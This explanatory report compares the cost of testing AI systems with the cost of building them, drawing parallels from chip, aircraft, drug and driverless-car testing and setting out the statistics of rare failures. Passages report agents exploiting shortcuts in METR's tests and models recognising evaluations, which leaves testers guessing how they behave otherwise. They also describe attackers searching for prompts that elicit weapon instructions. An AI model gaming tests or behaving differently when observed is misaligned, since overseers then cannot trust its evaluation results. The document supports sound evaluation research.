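# The cost of testing AI systems and who pays for it

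## What does it mean to say that testing an AI system costs more than building it?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that build AI systems run evaluations throughout development, and universities, government institutes and specialist firms run others from outside. These tests use computing power and experts' time, and they can delay a release. Some researchers and engineers now argue that testing can cost more than building. Whether they are right depends heavily on what they count as building, which can mean training a model for hundreds of millions of dollars or having a model write a piece of code in a few seconds.

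### How developers build an AI system, and where they test it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which often overlap. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a program made of many connected processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Post-training then fits the model to a purpose, for instance by training it further on examples of good answers or by rewarding output that people prefer.

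The fourth stage turns the model into a system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Deployment comes next, followed by monitoring and updates. One company doesn't have to do all of this. A firm can build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model and pay for pre-training only through the price of using that model.

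Testing takes place at most of these points. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during pre-training and can measure each one. In post-training they typically alternate between changing the model and testing it until the results meet their specification. The finished system needs its own tests because the software around a model can change how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may enable a new tool or relax a filter after a test, so the result no longer describes the product. Conclusions about a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

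Developers pre-train a given model once but pay for testing repeatedly. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing of AI agents, describes development cycles with dozens of passes through a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). At a few hundred dollars a pass, the total cost becomes substantial.

### One-off costs and the cost of each use

A test of an early chatbot could be little more than a list of questions and a way to mark the answers. Many current systems work as agents, which take many steps and use tools to do things like run code or browse the web. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after mistakes.

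Much of the expense comes before a system first attempts a task. Someone has to write the tasks, confirm that they are solvable and build a grader. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published test costs on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers and the grader applies 8,316 criteria. Many tests also need a human baseline, the measured time or score of skilled people on the same tasks. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, the evaluation organisation METR collected 71 attempts by experts. If testers need to see confidential material, they and the company must also arrange legal agreements and secure access, for example through monitored computers or work on the company's premises.

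Other costs return with every use. Suppose that a test costs *F* to create and contains *m* tasks, that the system attempts each task *k* times, that one run costs *r* and its grading *g*, and that expert review of the results costs *h*. Using the test *N* times then costs

*F* + *N* × (*m* × *k* × (*r* + *g*) + *h*).

When a test is widely reused, the share of *F* in each use becomes small. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that design neural networks, is an extreme example. Training its networks in advance took more than 100 years of processor time, but later researchers could then look up results instead of spending between one and more than 100 processor-hours on each run. This approach fails if the test soon reaches saturation, the point at which systems do so well that it no longer measures them, because somebody must then pay *F* again for a replacement.

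Grading and repeated runs add more to the cost of a test than they might seem to. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project for sharing test results, assumes that using a second AI model as a grader adds 60% to the number of tokens a test uses. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies price the use of their models. Repeated runs matter because agents perform inconsistently. In one result on τ-bench, a customer-service test, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Measuring that consistency means paying for eight times as many runs.

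Expert review can change a result just as much. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those runs the estimate was about 6 hours.

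Cheaper AI models do not necessarily bring these costs down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising while the price of using models fell, which it attributes to testers running larger models that reason at greater length. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the average cost stayed roughly constant. A developer's own bill also understates the total spent on testing a model when a university group or an auditor pays to run the same benchmark on it.

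### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version of the claim compares testing with training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level. The cost of building such a model depends on what is counted. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of the equivalent budget, though the estimates have wide error bars. A testing budget equal to the cost of OpenAI's final training runs would therefore have been only about a tenth of its spending on research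 and development computing.

Staff costs come on top of that. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, which also published Denain and Wu's work, put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Many of the experiments in a research budget are also tests of which ideas work, so an accountant could count them as either building or testing.

For this version to be true, testing one model would have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that threshold is rising. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers. The Hugging Face survey calls evaluation "a rounding error" compared with training runs that cost $50 million to $100 million. Testing could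 still cost as much as building if society demanded proof that a serious failure is extremely rare, which takes a very large number of runs, or if the cost of testing included the revenue a company loses while a finished model waits for its results.

A firm that trains a small model or builds a product on an existing one can spend less on building than it would need to spend to learn whether the product is fit for its use, because it starts from work that others have paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning, a form of further training, reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding pre-training. The cost of a good test does not fall in proportion. A medical chatbot needs enough medical questions, and enough doctors to mark the answers, whether its makers spent a thousand dollars on it or a million.

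Published cases in which testing seems to cost more than building need careful interpretation. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how models change during training. Perlitz and colleagues, who work on efficient benchmarking, noted that evaluating all these checkpoints may cost more than pre-training. However, few developers need to examine a model at 154 points. The ratio is higher for The Well, a collection of physics datasets. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on a single chip, and the full protocol calls for five training settings on each of 16 datasets, or 80 training runs. But the test here consists of those training runs, and a physicist interested in one dataset could skip most of them.

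Testing appears to be a smaller expense in ordinary business use. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats another source's figure that evaluation can easily take 10–15% of what an organisation spends on running AI models in production. That is a large overhead but still far below the running costs, and we can infer little from it about how testing compares with building. A product maker's own tests may also be insufficient. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

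The narrowest version of the claim concerns a single piece of work, such as a program, a legal memo or a translation. Here, building means producing the item, and testing means verifying that it is as it should be. *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026), from the trade publication LeadDev, says of software, "AI made code cheap. Verification is now expensive." It describes skilled engineers who spend their days auditing machine output. An MIT Sloan article on the economist Christian Catalini's work advises managers to automate only as fast as they can trust the results.

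Checking an AI system's work can easily cost more than producing it. If a model writes a program for two dollars and an engineer on $80 an hour needs half an hour to review it, checking costs twenty times as much as production. The AI can still save money, since the engineer might have needed a whole day to write the program by hand. Checking is less likely to cost more than production when a computer can do it, as with some mathematics and code, or when the system is reliable enough for people to check only a sample of its work.

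### How the cost depends on the confidence wanted

A tester can nearly always pay for more evidence, so a test doesn't have the definite price that all three comparisons assume. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget for its cyberattack exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Testing only at the smaller budget would have cost less but underestimated performance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard test reports, asks testers to explain how they weighed cost and speed against the strength of the evidence.

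Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for this choice. They focus on audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Audits are meant to provide assurance, the degree of justified confidence that a check gives people who did not carry it out. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

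| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, used from outside; some internal documents | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
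| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The internals of all models; any process or decision | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus chips, facilities and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion; a compromised supply of chips | Several million dollars a year |

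At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They accept most of what the company tells them and learn little about its other systems. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations, confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions really get made. These checks can expose negligence and selective reporting of good results.

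AAL-3 adds an account of the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would probably show up. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, take chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This level is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties.

The authors call their cost figures loose and very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so the figures for those two levels are not based on completed audits and deserve particular caution. Besides the auditor's fee, audits at higher levels tie up the company's own capacity and expose more of its secrets.

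For less severe risks, the paper accepts that a high level of assurance can cost more than the added safety is worth. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It reserves AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, in which neither side could safely take the other's word.

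## Why do some industries spend more on checking than on building?

Engineers and drug companies spent more on checking than on building long before the question came up for AI. The ratio of checking to building costs tends to be high where errors are expensive to correct late, checkers have many situations to cover, or a regulator or customer demands strong proof. As with AI, the ratio also depends on which activities count as building.

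### Software and chips

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks proposed a scheduling rule that engineers still quote. Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the whole system. Testing therefore takes three times as long as coding, but only as long as planning and coding together. The testing half also includes the time programmers spend fixing the errors they find.

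Brooks thought managers underestimate testing because programmers expect fewer errors than they have made. A delay in the final test is also unusually expensive, since the project has its full staff by then and customers have made plans around the delivery date. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half the schedule on testing, but most ended up doing so. He published no figures for those projects, so the rule rests on his judgement as an experienced manager.

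Chip designers have more reason than software developers to find errors early. A software company can send out a correction, but a chip maker that finds a fault in finished silicon usually has to change the design and manufacture it again, which the industry calls a respin. Engineers therefore simulate a design at length before production to verify that it meets its specification. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, verification took roughly half of project time. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

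Staffing figures suggest that verification takes a larger share. According to Siemens' *Part 8* (2022), part of its write-up of an earlier survey, the average project had about one verification engineer for every design engineer at peak staffing. For processors, five verification engineers per design engineer was not unusual. Design engineers also spent 49% of their own time on verification. If peak staffing is typical of a whole project, verification took about three-quarters of all engineering effort, and more than 90% in a five-to-one team. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a trade-press account, puts verification at about 70% of total time.

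Much of this effort comes from the number of possible cases. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> years. Engineers have to choose which cases to simulate and prove what they can about the rest. Reusing parts that are already verified reduces the work. The *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020) found that projects with very little verification typically assembled such parts into a new product, while projects with a lot of verification often had many newly designed parts.

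Even this much checking misses faults. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of chip projects had a first manufactured version ready for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Processors and AI accelerators were heavily represented in the sample, so the figure for the whole industry may be higher.

The best-known example of an error that got past testing is the Pentium division bug. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table, and a few of the entries were missing. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After IBM stopped shipping computers that contained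 the chip, Intel offered everyone a replacement, without an order from any regulator, and took a charge of $475 million. Intel later used mathematical proof to check its arithmetic circuits, which made commercial sense after such a large loss from a single fault.

### The price of a proof

The seL4 project provides an unusually clear measure of what it costs to prove software correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use memory and hardware. In 2009 a research team in Australia completed a proof, with every step checked by computer, that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified.

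The team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the seL4 kernel, including a prototype in another language. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went on general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse and 11 on work specific to seL4. The team expected a similar kernel to need about 2 person-years of building and 6 of proof. The ratio of proof to building is therefore about nine to one if the project pays for the tools, five to one if someone else does, and three to one for a later, similar kernel. AI systems that write proofs may change the ratio again.

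Students' projects and an adaptation of the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code before that stage of verification began in earnest. Proving the code correct then uncovered another 144, many of them simple slips such as typos. The proof still assumes, among other things, that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) and the hardware work correctly. It also can't establish that the specification describes what users want.

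A stricter standard of proof doesn't always cost more. A high-grade security certificate for seL4 would have cost $87 million, by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code. The team's proof took twenty person-years, which at research salaries would come to a small fraction of that, and the team considered it far stronger evidence than the certificate.

### Aircraft and drugs

An aircraft maker can't sell a passenger plane until a regulator has certified it. Companies usually meet the regulator's software requirements by following DO-178B, a standard introduced in 1992, or its successor, DO-178C. The standard sorts software into levels by the worst result of a failure. Level A covers software that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E covers software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's operation or the pilot's workload.

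Airbus engineers have attributed more than half of the cost of developing aircraft software to verification, and other estimates put verification at up to seven times the cost of all other development work. The engineers who published these figures were promoting mathematical proof as a cheaper alternative to testing.

One expensive requirement for Level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program raises the landing gear only if the plane is airborne, the pilot has moved the lever and the hydraulic pressure is normal. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four well-chosen tests can show this, while testing every combination would take eight. Large programs contain thousands of such decisions, and the testers must document their coverage for the regulator.

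*Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, concluded that aircraft software is relatively free from errors, though expensive. It is less clear which checks prevent the errors. Analysts who compared Level A code with Level B code found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies, even though Level A requires more testing. The report also cites computer scientist John Rushby's 2013 observation that every reported software incident on commercial aircraft came from wrong requirements for a component. The components met their requirements, but the requirements didn't fit the larger system.

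Drug companies face a different problem, because nobody can tell from a molecule's structure whether it will help patients more than it harms them. Since 1962, US law has required controlled trials as evidence that a new drug works. *Cost of Developing a New Drug* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2014) estimates from a sample of 106 drugs that, for each drug that wins approval, companies spend $430 million before human trials and $965 million during them, or 2.2 times as much, in 2013 prices. A typical drug reaches its first human trial 31 months after chemists first make it, and takes another 97 months to win approval.

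Most of the money spent on drug trials goes to drugs that fail. Only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, so the trial cost per approved drug includes the cost of testing the failures. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, calculated from the published version of the study that about $339 million of this cost went on trials of the successful drug and the remaining $626 million on trials of drugs that failed.

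The figure for earlier work is less certain. Companies can't assign all their early research to particular drugs, so DiMasi and colleagues inferred its cost from companies' total research spending, assuming that spending on early research came five years before spending on trials. Assuming four or six years instead made little difference. Love objects that the estimate uses no data on individual projects and ignores early research that governments paid for. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses contract prices to estimate trial costs, but takes the ratio of early to clinical spending from DiMasi's research group, so it can't confirm the group's figure for early work. The early stage also includes safety tests on animals, so some of its cost is for checking rather than building.

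The balance has changed a lot over time. The table shows the cost per approved drug in millions of 2013 dollars, including the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

| Period | Before human trials | Human trials | Trial cost per dollar of earlier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 109 | 70 | $0.64 |
| 1980s | 278 | 135 | $0.49 |
| 1990s to early 2000s | 436 | 608 | $1.39 |
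| 2000s to early 2010s | 1,098 | 1,460 | $1.33 |

The figures come from four successive studies with different samples, so small changes mean little. Companies were already running legally required trials in the 1970s, when the earlier work still cost more, so a legal requirement to test can coexist with very different ratios of trial costs to earlier costs. DiMasi and colleagues attribute the latest rise in total cost mainly to more expensive trials and a higher failure rate.

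### Checks that companies would make anyway

Chip makers verify their designs because they pay for respins and replacements themselves. Drug companies also have a commercial reason to run small early trials, which can stop them from spending more on a drug that doesn't work. They have less commercial reason to run large final trials. A Pentium owner could repeat a division and see that the answer was wrong, but a patient usually can't tell whether a drug affected their recovery, so a company could go on selling an ineffective drug for years.

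Aircraft software offers direct evidence because companies there carry out many checks under one standard. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) surveyed about 300 people in the US industry and asked how much their companies would spend on particular checks if the standard did not require them. For MC/DC, a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the logic in the code, 61% answered "substantially less" and 10% said they would spend nothing. But 73% said they would keep spending on quality assurance at or near its existing level, and about 66% said the same of traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to the code and tests that deal with it.

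Engineers used traceability in their own work, for example to see what a change would affect, but about 71% said MC/DC rarely or never found errors. Roughly three-quarters called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Yet of the 116 people who had found errors with it, 21 had found at least one critical to safety. A company judging only by its usual experience could reasonably drop such a check, while passengers would want it kept. The answers about what companies would cut were hypothetical and came from an industry that had complained about the rules, so they may overstate the real cuts.

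Some industries face both kinds of pressure. In 2020, 42% of the chip projects in Foster's survey were following a safety standard, for instance because the chips were for cars. Airlines and aircraft makers also lose business after a crash, whatever the law requires.

### How AI differs

The closest parallel to testing an AI model is probably the drug trial. Engineers can read an ordinary program and trace a requirement to the lines that fulfil it. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and its code does largely the same arithmetic for every input. Testers would learn very little from a coverage test such as MC/DC, because a harmless question and a dangerous one run through the same lines. They have to observe a sample of behaviour and generalise, as doctors do with patients. Reaching a given level of confidence this way costs more than it does with an ordinary program, and it becomes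 very expensive when the failures that matter are rare.

The lack of a full specification raises the cost of checking further. seL4's proof was possible because the team could write down exactly what the kernel should do. Nobody has done this for a general-purpose assistant, which has to answer medical questions, write software and refuse some requests while accepting others that look similar. People have to judge many of the results, and they may disagree. Older industries also struggle with specifications, as the aircraft incidents suggest, and Foster lists incorrect, incomplete and changing specifications among the causes of faults in chips. A missing specification can also reduce what a company actually spends, because without an agreed standard for passing, managers can stop testing when the money or time runs out.

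Frequent changes raise the ratio of checking to building if testers start again each time. A drug company can sell the same molecule for decades after one set of trials, but an AI company may alter its product every week. The seL4 team found that the effort of checking a small, local change was roughly proportional to its size, but a change that affected many parts of the kernel could take far more effort. One new system call, a service that the kernel offers to other programs, took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. Another feature added less than 5% to the code but affected assumptions throughout the proof, and verifying it took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort. AI developers face a similar difficulty because retraining a model to improve one skill can alter its behaviour elsewhere. In practice they can repeat only some of their tests after each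 change, which keeps costs down but leaves them less sure of the result.

A company that builds on an existing AI model might hope to save on testing, as chip designers do when they reuse verified parts. It will save less if the model behaves differently after the company adds its own instructions, data and tools. Chip designers face this problem too. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail even though every part passed its checks, because hardware, software and workloads interact in ways no team had examined.

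AI developers also have good reasons to spend a smaller share on checking than drug companies do. Failed candidates account for about two-thirds of drug companies' spending on trials. AI developers spend much less on failures because they don't usually throw away a model that fails a test. They can train it further, add a filter or restrict its use. The seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build, but the most capable AI models are very expensive to build, so even a thorough test can cost little compared with training.

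The ability to correct faults after release probably does the most to lower the ratio of spending on checking to spending on building. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw a bad update within hours, so it can leave some faults for users to find. This is reasonable for a clumsy answer or a broken feature, but it is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure does lasting damage, such as when a model helps someone carry out a serious attack. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also can't recall a faulty model. They can release a corrected version, but they can't make anyone delete the old one, so they have less control over a fault than Intel had over the Pentium's.

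## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

When a first failure could do lasting damage, developers need evidence before release that failure is unlikely. If their only evidence is a series of test runs without a failure, a short formula gives the number of runs they need. Those runs may cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to more than training a frontier model, depending on how rare the failure has to be and how much each run costs.

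### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction *p* of its runs and that the runs are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has seen *n* good runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* if a system with that rate would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time:

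(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the tester needs about 3/*p* runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of prompts that testers use to check whether models give harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it supports a claim that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than about 1 in 700 prompts. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313. The sets are more useful for ruling out common failures, since seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed for a claim of fewer than 1 in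 100.

If one run fails, the tester needs the chance of seeing *at most one* failure to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≤ 0.05.

For small *p*, a test that allows one failure needs about 4.7/*p* runs, and a test that allows two needs about 6.3/*p*. Testers should decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan for 3/*p* runs and extend the test to 4.7/*p* only after seeing a failure, a bad system gets a second chance to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

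Good systems can also fail the test under this rule. A system whose true failure rate is a third of the claimed limit has only a 37% chance of completing 3/*p* runs without a failure. If its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Allowing one failure in a longer test of 4.7/*p* runs raises that to 92%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore pay for a longer test or build a system much safer than the claim requires.

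### What the runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for the 21,730 AI agent runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or $1.84 a run. Harder tasks cost far more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an agent's attempt to replicate one PaperBench paper cost $400 in model use. The table applies the zero-failure rule to both prices.

| Claimed failure rate | Runs without a failure | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $400 a run |
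|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $1.2 million |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $12 million |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $1.2 billion |

A single failure during the 1-in-10,000 test would raise its cost to about $87,000 at the lower price and $19 million at the higher one. The largest figure in the table is more than twice what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. For developers of small models, the cost of testing exceeds the cost of training much sooner. The $10,000 that DeepSeek reportedly spent on fine-tuning one model would buy about 5,400 of the cheaper runs, enough to support a claim that the model fails at most 1 in 1,800 times.

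A failure rate of 1 in a million may still be too high, because a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce a thousand failures daily.

The table leaves out grading. PaperBench's relatively cheap AI grader costs $66 for each attempt at a paper, which would add about $2 million to the $12 million test. The table also assumes an unlimited supply of tasks. PaperBench has only 20 papers, so 30,000 runs would mean 1,500 attempts at each. Those attempts would show how consistently the agent handles these papers, but very little about how it would handle a new one. Testers who want to generalise also have to write new tasks.

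Running many tasks once each can miss failures because AI systems perform inconsistently. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models the same prompts repeatedly with the same settings. The estimated failure rate was near zero with only a few samples, but settled at a higher level after a moderate number of repeats.

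### Lessons from aircraft software and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through this arithmetic for a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so money is more often the obstacle for them than time.

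Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they are found, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug.

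The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers get them wrong. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system rarely fails.

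In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program that has run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only an even chance of running for the same time again without a failure. They also published debugging records from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, testing had lasted 22 times as long as the program's estimated average time to its next failure, and after 130 failures it had lasted 70 times as long. Testers tend to meet the most troublesome faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

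The aviation industry's certification guidance at the time set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. It relied on good practice and documentation instead, which helps explain why aircraft software companies spend so much on activities such as coverage testing, even though nobody can convert the results into a failure rate.

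*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, averaging 25 miles an hour day and night, would need about 12.5 years. The same test would take much less driving for more common events: 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

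Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. If the death rate were only 5% lower, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles. A company can therefore make a worthwhile safety improvement and have no practical way to demonstrate it by driving.

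By September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271 million miles without a driver, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but Waymo's cars drove those miles in public service, after the decision to release them. Evidence on ordinary crashes came sooner, from an independent study of roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

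### Why AI systems need more tests than the rule suggests

In a message that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Strigini agreed with the RAND calculation's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence. He also pointed out that the calculation assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same. Most AI systems change, and so does the way people use them.

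The rule applies when testers draw inputs at random from the same population as real use, and attackers depart furthest from that condition. Suppose that one prompt in a million leads a model to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary users would almost never type that prompt, but an attacker can search for it, use it every time and publish it. The failure rate among people who want the information could then approach 100%. Attackers can also repeat a prompt that rarely works. If it works 1% of the time, 69 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

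Ordinary users also do things that testers did not anticipate. If a test omits a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails on 1% of those requests, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, no matter how many tests it has passed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it into a figure for another.

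A tester who relies only on clean runs must start counting again after each update to the system, because even a repair can introduce a worse fault. Repeating the $55,000 test every week would cost about $2.9 million a year, and repeating the $12 million version would cost more than $600 million. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling customers, so testers may not know that they need to start again.

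*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that agent software and graders also change within weeks, so a public ranking may combine scores from different versions of the grading code. On one benchmark, correcting the grader moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Grading errors matter even more when testers look for rare failures. A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the number of runs required. A grader that raises a false alarm once in a thousand runs would produce about 30 alarms in a 30,000-run test with no real failures, and a person would have to investigate each one.

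A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly recognise evaluations, which leaves testers to guess how they would behave otherwise. If a model recognises 90% of test runs and behaves well on all of those, only the other 10% provide evidence about ordinary use, so a 1-in-10,000 claim needs 300,000 runs instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. Testers usually don't know what proportion of runs the model recognises and can't work it out by counting clean runs. They can make the tests more realistic, but this tends to make each run more expensive.

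### Getting by with fewer tests

All these calculations treat each run as either a pass or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it normally refuses may occasionally work. The researchers measure how often it works and call this the prompt's elicitation probability, *q*. They convert *q* to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), because at the top end of a large sample, the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds tends to rise linearly with ln *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set.

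They used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, and 34% were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Errors of that size may be acceptable when no other estimate is available, but the forecasts are much weaker evidence than a 95% confidence limit.

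The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population, that attackers don't adapt, and that the ten worst test prompts already show how the extremes are distributed. The researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. The method may also save less money than the smaller number of prompts suggests. In most experiments, they read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which takes little compute but requires access that outside testers may lack. When they measured *q* by sampling, they collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. Doing this with an agent would mean repeating whole tasks.

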